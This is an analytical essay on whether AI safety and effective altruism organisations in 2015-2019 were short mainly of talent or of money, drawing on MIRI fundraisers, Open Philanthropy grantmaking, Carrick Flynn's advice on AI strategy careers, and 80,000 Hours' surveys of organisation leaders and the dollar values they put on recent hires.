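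A year later Dewey was fairly confident that money could help technical research. In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, Dewey (2017) told an audience of effective altruists that academic machine learning already had people with the necessary skills, and that money could "just directly have an impact" there. A funder has to support professors, students and workshops at about the same time, because professors need students, students need professors who will supervise the subject, and both need somewhere to meet. Open Philanthropy had made large grants to Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley and Yoshua Bengio's institute in Montreal. It had also invited academics to a workshop and asked them to talk about alignment, and they took to the problems quickly.

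This is evidence against Todd's guess that only people who already cared about the dangers of AI were worth hiring. But Dewey said the questions Open Philanthropy cared about were unusual and hard to communicate, so he and his colleagues spent a lot of time talking to each professor and student before making a grant. So grants could bring in more technical researchers, but only about as fast as a few grantmakers could get to know them.

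MIRI's fundraising appeals give the longest record from a single employer, but they are advertisements, and MIRI had every reason to say that it could use more money. In July 2015 it had three researchers and two more about to start, and it told donors that $250,000 would pay for one to three others (MIRI 2015). That implies a cost of $83,000 to $250,000 per additional researcher, close to a salary plus overheads. MIRI expected to find these researchers among the best people at its summer workshops and fellows programme. According to its *Targets 1 and 2*, a team of eight would still be well below the limit of how fast it could grow. Four months before Todd published his article, MIRI was therefore not talent constrained by his definition, at least for the first few hires.

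Later events fit Todd's view better. MIRI later reported that donors had exceeded its first two targets, and it began its faster plan. But at the end of 2016 it had seven research fellows, only the middle of the range it had promised for the first $250,000 alone. This may be partly because MIRI was among the places losing researchers to the companies, so it could hire well and still not grow much.

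MIRI still needed money. Its main 2016 fundraiser raised $589,248 against a goal of $750,000, and *MIRI update and fundraising case* described MIRI as "still fairly funding-constrained" even though later donations made up the difference. MIRI was also looking for people who could write up technical work. Open Philanthropy then gave it a three-year grant, with $1.25 million due in 2018. In *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017), MIRI still expected to expand quickly only "funds allowing", but was substantially uncertain about how quickly it could hire.

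From then on, hiring was harder than raising money. MIRI aimed to add ten research staff by the end of 2019, helped by new research that needed skills "a lot easier to hire for" (MIRI, *2018 in review*, 2019). A year into the plan, it had added three. Its fundraiser that winter brought in $946,981, between its targets of $500,000 for business as usual and $1.2 million for faster growth (MIRI, 2018), and it already had about a year and a half of reserves. By December 2019 it had nearly reached its hiring goal, with eight people added and a ninth due in February. MIRI did turn the money into staff, but in roughly three years its main constraint had shifted from funding to hiring.

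Flint (2018), in *Opportunities for individual donors in AI safety*, considered how donors with less to give than Open Philanthropy could help. He thought that many of the largest organisations had run out of ways to use more money, and that big funders hoped to spend far more than these organisations' budgets. He called these early thoughts, and the funders had not published their plans. Eight months later MIRI was asking for up to $1.2 million, so he had underestimated how much more money at least one large organisation could use. He advised small donors to look for new groups and to think of each grant as a hire, asking who would join the field because of it.

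A small donor's failure to find a good opportunity is weak evidence that money was never a constraint. Open Philanthropy explained to individual donors that when it found a funding gap it wanted to fill, it often filled the whole gap with one grant. A person with $10,000 might then find nothing to fund, even in a part of the field where money had been the main obstacle a month before.

### AI strategy and "disentanglement research"

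Dewey was much less sure what to do about AI strategy, the study of how governments, companies and others should handle the arrival of very powerful AI. The work required people who understood geopolitics, the history of technology and machine learning, and no academic field trained them. Dewey said Open Philanthropy was "not really sure how to build this field" or where it would find the people. AI Impacts estimated that strategy budgets had grown by only about 20% in 2016, while the field's spending as a whole doubled.

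Carrick Flynn had been the main recruiter at the Future of Humanity Institute for over a year when he wrote *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* in September 2017. He said the field mainly lacked people who could do "disentanglement research", his own term for turning a vague problem into questions that other people can study (Flynn, 2017). His colleague Ben Garfinkel gave the example of working out the plausible ways in which advanced AI could develop and how policy should differ between them. AI might improve gradually, as industrial machinery did, or jump suddenly from roughly its present level to beyond human ability. Researchers who argued about this had trouble even explaining their views to each other. With a good list of scenarios, someone could at least say that a policy would help in two of them and do harm in a third.

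Flynn thought very few people could do this well, and that the ability had little to do with other talents. He had tried and failed himself. The only good sign that a candidate could do it was having done it before, which made recruiting difficult because hardly anyone had.

The rest of the field had to wait for these few people. Flynn didn't know whether governments should tighten intellectual property law for machine learning or set up a national AI laboratory, and he feared that a wrong choice would be hard to reverse. He could think of only three or four recommendations that seemed safe, such as funding safety research and avoiding an arms race. Until the strategy was clearer, people who were good at getting policies adopted had little to push for. The institute also needed four operations staff in the next few months, because it could not build up a research group without enough managers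 and administrators.

He therefore believed that a large majority of those who wanted to work on AI strategy, including "extremely talented people", could not yet contribute directly. He advised them to go to graduate school, build expertise and look for influential jobs, especially in the American federal government, to be ready when the field needed them. He suggested that anyone who thought they might be good at disentangling should pick a question, try it and send in the result. People with management or administrative experience could apply at once. He insisted that being turned away was no reflection on a person's value.

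AI strategy was as short of disentanglement researchers as any field could be, but it had nearly the opposite problem with able graduates in general. Flynn found the talent in the movement "astounding" and had no way to use most of it. He wrote this more than a year before the arguments over failed job applications.

Some of Flynn's reviewers questioned whether disentangling was so central, and the main disagreement was over how many well-defined questions were already available to work on. If there were plenty, the field could have employed ordinary researchers straight away. One commenter wondered why effective altruists were trying to train themselves for this when they could bring in economists, historians and policy experts who already had the knowledge, or visit professors in their office hours. Another commenter doubted that waiting made sense, because problems of this kind may never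 become clear enough to act on with confidence.

Flynn has since marked the post as one he no longer endorses. But the need he described still appeared in career advice in 2021, when *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation* listed disentanglement research among the things the field lacked, because nobody had yet clearly defined the field's key questions.

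## What surveys of organisation leaders found

Grant rounds and fundraising appeals show what one funder or employer could do with more money. To find out whether the movement's other employers were in the same position, 80,000 Hours surveyed their leaders in 2016, 2017 and 2018, and ran a fourth survey with the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2019. In all four surveys, leaders said they were shorter of talent than of money. But only about a fifth of them worked on AI safety, and it is unclear what kind of shortage they meant.

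### Who answered

80,000 Hours surveyed 16 organisations in August 2016. A year later it tried to include at least one person from every organisation that had full-time staff and whose founders identified strongly with effective altruism. Most respondents filled in the survey at the invitation-only EA Leaders Forum, and 80,000 Hours emailed it to organisations that had not attended. Thirty-eight people answered and six did not. 80,000 Hours ran the survey in much the same way at the next forum in June 2018, when 37 people answered and 18 did not.

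*EA Leaders Forum* (Gertler, 2019) reported the results of the fourth survey for the Centre for Effective Altruism. Of the 56 people who received the survey, 33 replied, some of them ordinary staff rather than leaders. Three of the Centre's employees had chosen the forum's guests by voting on a long list of names. In the comments on the post, the Centre's executive director said that the employees' choices probably reflected their own networks, and that calling the event a leaders' forum was probably a mistake.

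| Survey | Answers | Response rate | From AI safety bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | 16 organisations | unknown | 4 organisations |
| August 2017 | 38 people | 86% | 8 people |
| June 2018 | 37 people | 67% | 8 people |
| July 2019 | 33 people | 59% | at least 7 people |

The last column counts everyone from AI Impacts, MIRI, DeepMind, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, plus one person each from OpenAI and the Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2018. It may include people who didn't work on AI safety, because the Future of Humanity Institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk also worked on other dangers. It leaves out Open Philanthropy, although some of its staff made grants for AI safety. The counts are slightly uncertain because the organisations on the 2017 list add up to 36 people rather than 38, and because Gertler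 withheld the names of three small employers in 2019 to protect their staff's anonymity.

Jacy Reese, a respondent to the 2017 survey, objected to the sample in the comments on 80,000 Hours' announcement. By his count, 14 respondents worked on the effective altruism movement itself or on comparing causes, 12.5 on the far future, three on poverty and 1.5 on animals. He split one person between two causes and left out the five with no affiliation. He thought it misleading to call this group the leaders of effective altruism. 80,000 Hours' research director replied that he had looked for organisations that had helped to found the movement, or whose founders or present leaders belonged to it. He thought that neither the Against Malaria Foundation nor the Center for Human-Compatible AI qualified. The sample a year later included the Center.

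Reese was mainly worried about a different part of the survey, in which leaders said which causes deserved donations. A sample that leans towards the far future is more useful for learning about AI safety than one full of malaria charities. The requirement of full-time staff is a bigger problem, because it excluded some of the projects that were shortest of money, those that could not afford to employ anyone.

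### The ratings

A 2016 survey by 80,000 Hours used a single scale from 1 (mainly short of talent) to 5 (mainly short of funding), with 3 as neutral. The average was 2.1, or 1.6 when larger organisations were given more weight. But an organisation that badly needed both people and money would have had to choose 3, as would one that needed neither.

The same survey found that management teams spent an average of 12% of their time on fundraising and 9% on hiring, which is odd if hiring was the harder problem. 80,000 Hours suggested that leaders might believe the right candidates did not exist, might be putting too little effort into hiring, or might spend a lot of time keeping the staff they had.

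From 2017 respondents gave separate ratings for talent and funding, from 0 to 4.

| | Talent, average | Talent, median | Funding, average | Funding, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2.5 | 3 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 2018 | 2.8 | 3 | 1.5 | 2 |

These are the averages 80,000 Hours published each year. In its 2018 report, it gave the 2017 averages as 2.6 and 1.1 without explaining the change. The change may have come from its decision to stop weighting answers by the size of each organisation's budget. The gap between talent and funding is 1.3 to 1.5 points on any of these figures. Leaders also felt slightly shorter of money in 2018 than in 2017.

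The answers from Open Philanthropy's staff could account for only a small part of the gap between the funding and talent scores. Open Philanthropy had billions of dollars to give away, and it supplied four of the 37 respondents in 2018, more than any other organisation. Even if all four had put 0 for funding and 4 for talent, the rest of the roughly 35 people who answered these questions would have averaged about 1.7 for funding and 2.6 for talent.

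It is much harder to draw conclusions about AI safety, because 80,000 Hours promised respondents anonymity and did not publish separate ratings for each cause. For funding in 2018, it reported an average of 1.5 and a median of 2, with tenth and ninetieth percentiles of 0 and 3. The eight respondents from AI safety organisations could all have answered 0, or all answered 3, and there were enough other respondents for the overall figures to be the same. The ratings are therefore compatible with the AI safety field having all the money it wanted or being quite short of it.

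The ratings also have no unit. Suppose one institute advertises for a researcher and gets ten poor applications. Another gets a hundred, twenty of them excellent, but its only experienced manager can supervise just two new people. Both directors might rate their talent constraint as 3, because each lacks someone they need. Better applicants would help the first institute, but the second would still have to turn away most of its excellent applicants.

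Almost any employer would like better applicants, too, and 80,000 Hours had no ordinary charities or companies for comparison. The closest comparison was an extra survey in 2018 of staff at animal and poverty organisations. Nine of them rated their constraints from 1 to 5, averaging 3.6 for talent and 2.6 for funding. Subtracting one point to match the main survey gives 2.6 and 1.6, very close to the ratings from the movement's leaders. Yet Spartz estimated that same year that work on global poverty was short mainly of money. If employers in such different causes give similar ratings, the ratings are probably weak evidence of which causes are short of money.

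The 2019 survey was better in this respect because it defined both ends of the talent scale. A score of 1 meant an organisation could hire many outstanding candidates if it chose to, or if it had the money or the capacity to absorb them. A score of 5 meant it could not get any of the people it needed to grow, or was losing good staff. The second institute should therefore have scored close to 1. Gertler added a point to the 2018 ratings to compare them with the new ones, and concluded that leaders' views had changed very little. This is some evidence that leaders really found suitable applicants scarce, though it depends on how carefully they read the definitions. Gertler thought established organisations might have found money and people about as fast as they grew, and expected newer and smaller ones to answer differently.

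### Asking about talent and money in other ways

80,000 Hours also asked a question with more meaningful units in 2017. It asked leaders how much more good their organisations would do over the next three years if their funding doubled, and how much more if their "quality-adjusted pool of applicants" doubled. Eighteen people answered.

| | Doubled funding | Doubled applicant pool |
|---|---|---|
| Average, weighted by organisation's size | 28% more good | 49% more good |
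| Simple average | 36% | 48% |
| Median | 28% | 40% |
| Tenth to ninetieth percentile | 4% to 71% | 22% to 86% |

On average, then, more applicants would have helped more than more money. But doubling an applicant pool can mean several things. If an institute has fifty applicants for one post and two of them are good enough, a doubled pool might contain a hundred applicants and four good ones. With only one post to fill, the institute gains only if the best of the four is better than the best of the two. Or the pool might contain the same fifty people, each able to do twice as much, so that the institute gets two researchers' work for one salary. 80,000 Hours admitted that people might have read the question quite differently. When it asked about a larger hiring pool in 2018, some respondents considered only the benefit to their own organisations, not the benefit to the world as it had intended.

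Todd's 2015 definition compares a worker with a sum equal to her salary, but this question does not. For an institute with a budget of $1 million, doubling funding means another $1 million a year, but nobody knows what doubling its applicant pool would cost. It might take a few advertisements, or ten years of building a new academic field.

The answers can still give a rough idea of how strongly leaders thought their work responded to talent and to money. If the elasticity of output is the same at every level of funding or applicants, it is

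$$\frac{\ln 1.28}{\ln 2}\approx 0.36 \text{ for funding, and } \frac{\ln 1.49}{\ln 2}\approx 0.58 \text{ for applicants}$$

Using medians, the figure for applicants falls to 0.49. So the leaders thought output responded about 1.4 to 1.6 times as strongly to the applicant pool as to funding. Todd's definition requires a *much* stronger response to talent, and whether this difference is large enough is debatable. It is far smaller than the imbalance leaders implied when they put dollar values on their recent hires.

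The weighted averages also depend on very few people. 80,000 Hours gave each organisation a weight equal to its share of the total budget, so if only one person from GiveWell answered a question, that answer counted for 20% of the result.

Other answers show that leaders still thought extra money would be useful. At the 2017 forum, 80,000 Hours asked people to imagine that a well-informed donor in the movement had to give away all of their lottery winnings. Twenty people guessed how much good the donor would do with $1 billion compared with $100 million, and the median guess was 4.5 times as much. The donor could have spent the money on anything, including mosquito nets, so the guesses reflect the movement's opportunities as a whole rather than its job vacancies.

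Some organisations also wanted money urgently, which the average funding score of 1.5 does not show. In a 2018 survey, 80,000 Hours asked leaders what donation in three years' time would be worth as much as $100,000 today, and worked out a yearly discount rate from the answers. The median rate was 16%, but 12 of the 26 respondents had rates above 20%, and six had rates above 50%. At a rate of 50%, a leader would value $100,000 now as much as $337,500 three years later. In 2017, the highest rates came from young projects that could run out of money.

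Leaders seemed even more impatient for staff. 80,000 Hours asked how long they would have waited to get two people as good as their last good hire, rather than hiring that one person when they did. The median answer was two years, which implies a discount rate of 41%, the annual growth rate at which something doubles in two years. Three respondents would have waited six months. Some respondents had misunderstood the question, though. They said they placed little value on the second person because they did not need two people with the same skills, but the question allowed the second person to work elsewhere. 80,000 Hours warned readers not to rely on either set of discount rates.

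It also warned more generally that people had answered quickly. Many respondents in 2017 inverted their answers to one of the harder questions, writing 1/*x* where they meant *x*. More time does not seem to solve the problem entirely. When Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, ran a successor survey in 2024, it gave its 25 respondents half an hour, and several still said that their answers might change if they thought for longer.

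80,000 Hours said it was more confident in the 2017 survey because the 2018 results closely agreed with it. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would have been from independent samples, because many of the same organisations took part in both years and 80,000 Hours had emailed the second survey to people who had answered the first. 80,000 Hours also acknowledged that reading the published results might have influenced what people said about the value of their hires. By then it had been telling the movement for more than two years that talent was scarce.

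### The skills they wanted

Todd had defined a talent constraint in terms of a particular skill, so the lists of skills should be more useful than the ratings. 80,000 Hours asked leaders which skills their own organisations needed more of, and which effective altruism as a whole did. In 2018, leaders could choose up to six skills for each question and had to consider the next five years. The table shows how many leaders chose each skill.

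| Skill | Own organisation, 2017 | Whole movement, 2017 | Own organisation, 2018 | Whole movement, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 10 | 13 | 20 | 21 |
| Management | 15 | 18 | 20 | 17 |
| Generalist research | 20 | 13 | 19 | 14 |
| Government and policy | 6 | 23 | 7 | 23 |
| Machine learning and AI | 9 | 14 | 11 | 19 |

Machine learning matters most for AI safety. In 2018, eleven respondents wanted more machine learning expertise at their own organisations, so at least three of them must have worked outside the AI safety organisations. Nineteen thought the movement as a whole needed more, but most of the 37 respondents did not run AI research groups and were repeating what they had heard from colleagues who did. Their views are still useful evidence because people at the forum knew one another well, but they do not show that nineteen employers had vacancies for machine learning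 researchers.

Twenty-three people in each year said the movement needed government and policy experts, more than chose any other skill, but only six or seven wanted them for their own organisations. 80,000 Hours could not tell whether the experts were supposed to work in government, join policy organisations outside the movement or start new ones. A reader who trained in policy because of this result would have been preparing for a job that few of the people surveyed could offer. This fits Flynn's advice to build up expertise until the field could use it.

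Demand for some skills changed faster than most people can train. Seven of the 16 organisations in the 2016 survey wanted web developers, but a year later nobody thought the movement as a whole needed more of them. Mentions of operations (work such as running offices, budgets and hiring) as a need at leaders' own organisations rose from 10 in August 2017 to 20 in June 2018. In 2019 operations had 16 fewer mentions than in 2018, counting both questions and adjusting for the number of respondents. Gertler suggested that the movement might have begun to fill the gap. Leaders may also have been repeating what others were saying, since 80,000 Hours had published its article on the shortage of operations managers three months before the 2018 survey.

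The ranking also depends on which options respondents are offered. In 2017 the most popular option combined good calibration (being only as confident as the evidence justifies), wide knowledge and the ability to work out what is important. 80,000 Hours conceded that this was frustratingly vague, rather like asking for really smart people. It did not offer the same option in 2018, and the closest one, the "hustle" to work out what matters and set priorities, came sixth.

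The skills at the bottom of the list show that the leaders were not asking for more keen, intelligent people in general. In 2017, eight people wanted colleagues who were extremely enthusiastic about reducing threats to humanity's survival, but nobody thought the movement as a whole needed more of them. Philosophers got two mentions in each year. 80,000 Hours thought the movement already had plenty of both.

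But when 80,000 Hours asked what most often decided whom they hired, leaders put general mental ability, fit with the team and good judgement ahead of specific skills, which 80,000 Hours found surprising. The two answers are compatible if employers first reject people who lack the necessary skill and then choose among the rest by general ability. Even so, learning one of the scarce skills did not guarantee an applicant a job.

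Leaders in the 2024 survey rated leadership and strategy 6.8 out of 7 on average for their value to the movement over the next five years, according to Rethink Priorities. Management, government and policy expertise, and media skills also scored highly, while philosophical training scored 3.0.

### Where people got stuck

At the 2017 forum, 80,000 Hours ran a separate survey about how people become involved in effective altruism. It divided the process into five steps: hearing about the movement, becoming interested, taking some moderate action, dedicating oneself to important work, and achieving more in that work. Twenty-two people, about 60% of attendees, said which step they thought most limited the good the movement could do.

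Most of the leaders thought the movement had more trouble getting people who were already involved into the most valuable work, and then helping them do it well, than it had with the earlier steps. The 2018 results were almost identical, though nine staff of animal and poverty organisations put more weight on attracting interest and getting people to take a first step. 80,000 Hours agreed with the leaders, and over the previous year it had shifted its own material from the first three steps to the last two.

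A committed person might not move into important work because she doesn't want to change careers, lacks the right skills, or applies and finds that nobody has room for her. Better career advice might help with the first two problems, but if the third is common, encouraging more people to apply will only increase the number turned away. The survey question did not distinguish between these reasons. It also counted people who gave more than $1 million as dedicated, so a leader who wanted more large donors could have chosen the same answer as one who wanted more AI researchers.

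Gertler published 17 remarks from 2019 in which respondents described what limited their organisations besides talent and funding. Eleven concerned a lack of capacity to manage, supervise, mentor, train or absorb people. One organisation could have hired more researchers if it had been able to supervise them better. Another said that learning to do new kinds of work, and training people in it, held it back much more than "the availability of good candidates". Others blamed university bureaucracy, or had stopped hiring because they had no permanent chief executive.

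These remarks answered a question about *other* constraints, so they cannot show that capacity mattered more than talent. They show that an entry bottleneck was common among the same employers who rated talent as scarce. One respondent, asked about problems in the movement, said that a disproportionate focus on AI had led to too much funding in the area and left many people frustrated because they had trouble contributing.

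An organisation that is short of managers can need talent and still turn away good applicants. Suppose an institute has three managers, and each can train two new researchers a year. It can take six a year, whether twenty good people apply or two hundred. The director can truthfully say he is desperate for talent, because a fourth manager would let him take two more researchers every year. He will still have to reject most of the good researchers who apply.

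## The dollar values leaders put on recent hires

In 2017 and 2018, 80,000 Hours also asked the leaders how much money would make up for losing a recent hire for three years. The median answer in 2018 was $3 million for a senior hire. 80,000 Hours recognized that this was far more than a typical salary, and that readers would wonder why employers who valued their staff so highly were not hiring very quickly. Part of the explanation is that the leaders were valuing people they already employed, who can be worth much more than the next person to apply.

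### Two questions about losing someone

In 2017, 80,000 Hours asked leaders to think of a typical recent hire and imagine that nobody could have hired that person for another three years. In 2018, it asked them to imagine instead that the person had to stop working for them or anyone else for the next three years. Each time, leaders had to name a sum that would make them equally happy with or without the deal.

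Suppose a director hired a researcher in January and answers the survey that summer. Under the 2017 wording, she would have started three years later, so he would not have spent the spring training her and might have hired somebody else in January. Under the 2018 wording, he has already trained her and loses her in the middle of her projects. He should probably ask for more money under the 2018 wording, even if his opinion of her is the same.

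80,000 Hours did not clearly distinguish between the two questions in its own summaries. In 2017 it described the hire as disappearing for three years, which is closer to the 2018 question. In 2018 it described making the right person available three years earlier, which is closer to the earlier question.

Both questions were about compensation for a loss, and people often want more money to give up something they have than they would pay to get it. 80,000 Hours acknowledged this in a May 2019 recap, *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* It thought a better question would compare gaining people with gaining money, or losing people with losing money.

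The sums come on top of salaries, because an employer who loses a researcher also stops paying her. In theory, a leader's answer should equal the researcher's value-add. In the recap, this means the extra good the organisation does because of her, minus her salary, the value of the management time she takes up, and any other downsides of hiring her, such as damage to the culture.

### What the leaders answered

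| | Senior hire, 2017 | Senior hire, 2018 | Junior hire, 2017 | Junior hire, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who answered | 24 | 27 | 23 | 26 |
| Median | $1.0 million | $3.0 million | $250,000 | $450,000 |
| Average | $8.2 million | $7.4 million | $1.3 million | $1.05 million |
| Tenth percentile | $500,000 | $380,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 |
| Ninetieth percentile | $19 million | $20 million | $1.0 million | $3.2 million |

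The junior hires included research assistants, administrators, events organisers and web developers. If the 2018 median is right, a typical one was worth $150,000 a year to the employer beyond the cost of their salary. Someone who donated to the same employer instead of working there would have had to give about that much every year to do as much good.

The senior hires included directors of research and operations, chief executives, and founders. An organisation might collapse without its founder, so some of the highest dollar values may be for jobs that were never open to applicants.

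In 2018, leaders' valuations varied so widely that the ninetieth percentile was about fifty times the tenth for both senior and junior hires. Nine of the 27 people who valued a senior hire said $10 million or more, and seven people valued a junior hire at $1 million or more.

A few very large answers pulled up the averages. 80,000 Hours first reported the 2017 average for a senior hire as $7.6 million, or $3.6 million without one outlier. (A year later it gave the 2017 average as $8.2 million without explaining the change.) With 24 people answering, the original figures imply that one leader valued a senior hire at about $100 million. 80,000 Hours checked this answer and said it was not an error. The same answer raised the average from $4.1 million to $12.8 million when 80,000 Hours gave more weight to organisations with larger budgets. The junior average for 2017 is higher than the ninetieth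 percentile, so two or three people must account for most of it. The medians are a much better guide to what a typical leader thought.

80,000 Hours called the 2018 answers "very similar" to those of 2017. The averages were similar, falling by 10 to 20%, but the senior median tripled and the junior median rose by 80%. It is hard to tell whether leaders had come to value their staff more, because only about 25 people answered each time, 80,000 Hours had changed the question, and the first year's results may have influenced the second year's answers. 80,000 Hours also did not publish separate figures for the AI safety organisations.

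### What a funder should pay for an AI safety researcher

One other question in the 2018 survey was directly about AI safety. 80,000 Hours asked how much Open Philanthropy should be willing to pay to add a person to the movement immediately, if that person could get a particular kind of job. Eighteen people answered.

| Person added | Median | Average | Tenth to ninetieth percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
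| Technical AI safety researcher at OpenAI, DeepMind or MIRI | $2.5 million | $3.3 million | $350,000 to $8.2 million |
| AI strategy researcher at OpenAI, DeepMind or the Future of Humanity Institute | $1.43 million | $4.0 million | $190,000 to $10 million |
| Senior US government security official working on AI | $2.5 million | $11.8 million | $450,000 to $21.5 million |
| Policy researcher on catastrophic biological risks | $950,000 | $1.6 million | $250,000 to $3.8 million |
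| China specialist about to start a master's degree there | $1.0 million | $2.1 million | $70,000 to $5.9 million |

These people would not otherwise have joined the movement, so the answers should cover their whole careers, while the recent-hire valuations cover three years. 80,000 Hours thought the difference might be smaller than it looks, because the same leaders strongly preferred to have staff sooner. At their median discount rate for staff, 41% a year, the first three years account for 64% of the value of a worker who stays forever, compared with 14% at a rate of 5%.

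80,000 Hours found the results hard to interpret because each answer depended on what the respondent assumed Open Philanthropy would otherwise do with the money. One respondent might have assumed that $2.5 million for a researcher would come out of that year's grants for AI safety and similar work, and another that it would come out of the last money Open Philanthropy ever spent, perhaps on global health thirty years later. Someone who thinks the later grants will do much less good should be willing to pay much more for the researcher.

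With these reservations, the answers support the claim that AI safety was short of people. The typical respondent thought a funder should pay a great deal for one more person who could do technical safety research at a leading group. But 80,000 Hours specified that the person could get such a job, and an applicant doesn't know whether they can. If one promising student in ten reaches that level, a median of $2.5 million implies an average of $250,000 per student, before subtracting the cost of training all ten.

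### Why a high value may mean little to an applicant

The recent-hire valuations are not absurd on their face. In its recap, 80,000 Hours gave the example of GiveWell, which had about 25 employees and directed around $100 million a year to charities, or $4 million per employee. If a new researcher makes GiveWell's recommendations 3% better, she adds the equivalent of $3 million a year. 80,000 Hours offered this only to show that a reasonable calculation can produce a very large number. The same calculation is harder for an AI safety institute because its results can't be measured in donations.

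Even if every leader answered accurately, though, an applicant couldn't conclude that an employer would gain $450,000 by hiring him.

#### The employer has already found and trained the person

In an October 2018 forum post, *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value*, 80,000 Hours explained the high values mainly by the difficulty of replacing a recent hire. An employer has already paid to find, select and train her and has had time to learn to trust her. To replace her, it would have to do all this again with someone who might not work out.

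The difference can be large, as an invented example shows. Suppose a new researcher has an even chance of working out. If she does, she is worth $450,000 over three years, and if she doesn't, she costs her employer $100,000 in wasted time. Either way, finding her takes senior staff time worth another $100,000. A director would want $450,000 to give up a researcher who has already worked out, but could expect to gain only $75,000 by looking for another.

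The staff member who wrote the question explained in the comments that he had asked about past hires because he thought leaders could say fairly reliably how they currently felt about a colleague. If he had asked what they had expected before hiring her, they might have given their current view instead. He also thought they would find it hard to predict how well future searches would go. In retrospect, he thought that asking about past hires had probably been a mistake, because the value of a past hire and the expected value of a future one differ much more than most readers realised.

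If this is the main reason for the high figures, then vetting is a key bottleneck, as 80,000 Hours put it in the recap. Employers would gain more from an easier way to identify good candidates than from more applicants.

#### The employer may have little use for more donations

A leader may name a huge sum because he values the hire highly or because he places little value on extra money. For example, the director of a hypothetical institute might think a researcher's next three years of work will do as much good as $300,000 given to a good charity elsewhere. If his institute is short of money, and an extra dollar does as much good there as elsewhere, he would ask for $300,000 to give up the researcher. If a large funder already pays for everything he has planned, so that an extra dollar for the institute does only a tenth as much good, he would ask for $3 million for the same researcher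 doing the same work.

In general, if *V* is the value of the hire's work in dollars given elsewhere, and *m* is the good done by an extra dollar for the institute compared with a dollar given elsewhere, then

$$\text{compensation} = \frac{V}{m}$$

As *m* approaches zero, no sum is large enough. The director could avoid this by imagining that he gave the $3 million to other charities. He would then ask for only $300,000, since that would do as much good as the researcher. 80,000 Hours suspected that many leaders did not think of this, because it had asked them to weigh an employee against donations to their own organisation.

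A person deciding whether to donate to this institute or work for it should clearly work for it. But she can infer very little from the $3 million about whether to work there or donate to somebody who needs the money.

This also partly answers Naik's question about why employers who value staff so highly don't pay them more. 80,000 Hours pointed out that the leaders were imagining giving up additional donations, and would have answered differently if the money had come out of their existing budgets. A director with $1 million a year to spend could sincerely turn down a hypothetical $3 million donation to keep his head of research, but he couldn't pay her $1 million a year because that would take his whole budget.

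#### Good candidates also take up managers' time

In the recap, 80,000 Hours imagined three candidates, each of whom would take up management time worth $100,000 a year.

| Candidate | Produces in a year | Management time | Value-add |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $150,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| B | $110,000 | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| C | $100,000 | $100,000 | $0 |

A produces only 36% more than B but adds five times as much value for the employer. C produces two-thirds as much as A, which may be very good work, but the employer gains nothing by hiring him. If the management time were worth $120,000, A would still be worth hiring, but the employer would do better to leave the job empty than to hire B.

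If the leader in the example forgets about management time, he overstates his answer, valuing A at $150,000 a year, three times her value-add. 80,000 Hours thought that leaders could easily have made this mistake. When a colleague leaves, the work she did is obvious, but it takes more thought to work out what her manager would do with the free hours.

In practice the differences may be even larger, because strong staff often need less supervision than weak ones. An employer who hires one or two people from a large pool is also choosing among its most unusual members, who tend to be further apart than people near the middle. 80,000 Hours gave the example of a hundred people whose heights follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. The tallest and second tallest will differ by about as much as the 36th and 50th tallest.

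An applicant's contribution also depends on who would get the job instead. If A turns it down and B takes it, the employer loses $40,000 a year. The loss to the world may be larger or smaller, depending on what A and B would otherwise do. If B would have found an equally useful job elsewhere, A does more good by taking this one and leaving B free to take the other. If B would have been out of work, A adds only the $40,000, and she might do more good by earning to give.

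### Could one more hire be worth nothing?

80,000 Hours wrote in its October post that the figures were most relevant to a person deciding whether to accept a job offer, earn to give or work elsewhere. A commenter addressed as Alex, who had worked on recruiting for an employer outside the movement, disagreed. Alex argued that an employer making an offer has spent only the time it took to assess the candidate. It still has to train her and slowly build trust with her, and she may not fit in. Alex thought these later burdens were much larger, so every new explanation of why hiring is expensive was another reason to earn to give, because a donor doesn't impose them.

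The person who wrote the survey question guessed that an employer had paid about half the hiring costs by the time it made an offer. He also thought the costs might cancel out, since a donation that funds a new employee puts the organisation through the same hiring process. Alex replied that employers who could only grow so fast would spend extra money on things like higher salaries, advertising or grants to others, rather than on hiring.

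Todd then offered a simple model in which an organisation spends $1 million a year and produces $10 million of value. One more hire might add $1 million a year, increasing its impact by 10%, but its senior staff could easily have something more important to do than look for that person. Todd thought this explained why such organisations hired slowly, and was still consistent with a new employee doing more good there than by earning to give.

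Alex used the same model to reach a very different conclusion, that one more hire could be worth approximately zero. If everyone who might take the job decided overnight to earn to give instead, the world wouldn't lose $1 million, because senior staff could spend the time they would have spent hiring on something else. If they had something more important to do, the world would be better off. If the organisation was already dividing its time sensibly between hiring and other work, the last hour spent on hiring did about as much good as the last hour spent on anything else, so losing the hire would make almost no difference.

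Todd answered that this way of counting makes almost everything look bad. If you subtract the value of the best alternative from every action, only the best one comes out above zero, so a value close to zero is good. He preferred to rank the things that senior staff could do.

Alex had subtracted only the value of other uses of senior staff time, though. If a hire would produce $1 million and the same staff time could otherwise produce $950,000, the applicant adds $50,000 by taking the job and gives up whatever she could have donated. Alex called that "awful" rather than good, and worried that Todd's wording would persuade people who could donate nearly $1 million to take the job instead.

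In his last long reply, Todd said they had been discussing different things, because he had wanted to explain why organisations hired slowly. He agreed that the survey figures left out the cost of finding and choosing someone, and that a person considering a job should use a lower number. But he thought leaders had probably tried to subtract the cost of managing a hire afterwards. If a new fundraiser brings in $1 million, takes up management time that would have brought in $800,000, and earns $100,000, a leader should ask for $100,000 to lose her. Asking for $1 million instead would be an odd mistake.

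Todd then estimated how much lower the number should be. Hiring someone might take a month of senior staff time, which might be worth five months of junior time. Five months is 14% of three years, so this would reduce the 2018 junior median from $450,000 to about $390,000.

Alex's result depends on which hire is meant. In the example with three candidates, A adds $50,000 but C adds nothing, and an employer with a fourth opening would gain nothing by giving it to someone like C. The leaders were asked about typical people they had already chosen, who should be more like A, while Alex asked about the next person they might hire. Todd's correction of 14% seems too small for the next hire. It includes a month of searching but not the chance that the hire fails, and it relies on the leaders having remembered to subtract management time.

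### The recap of May 2019 and the genie

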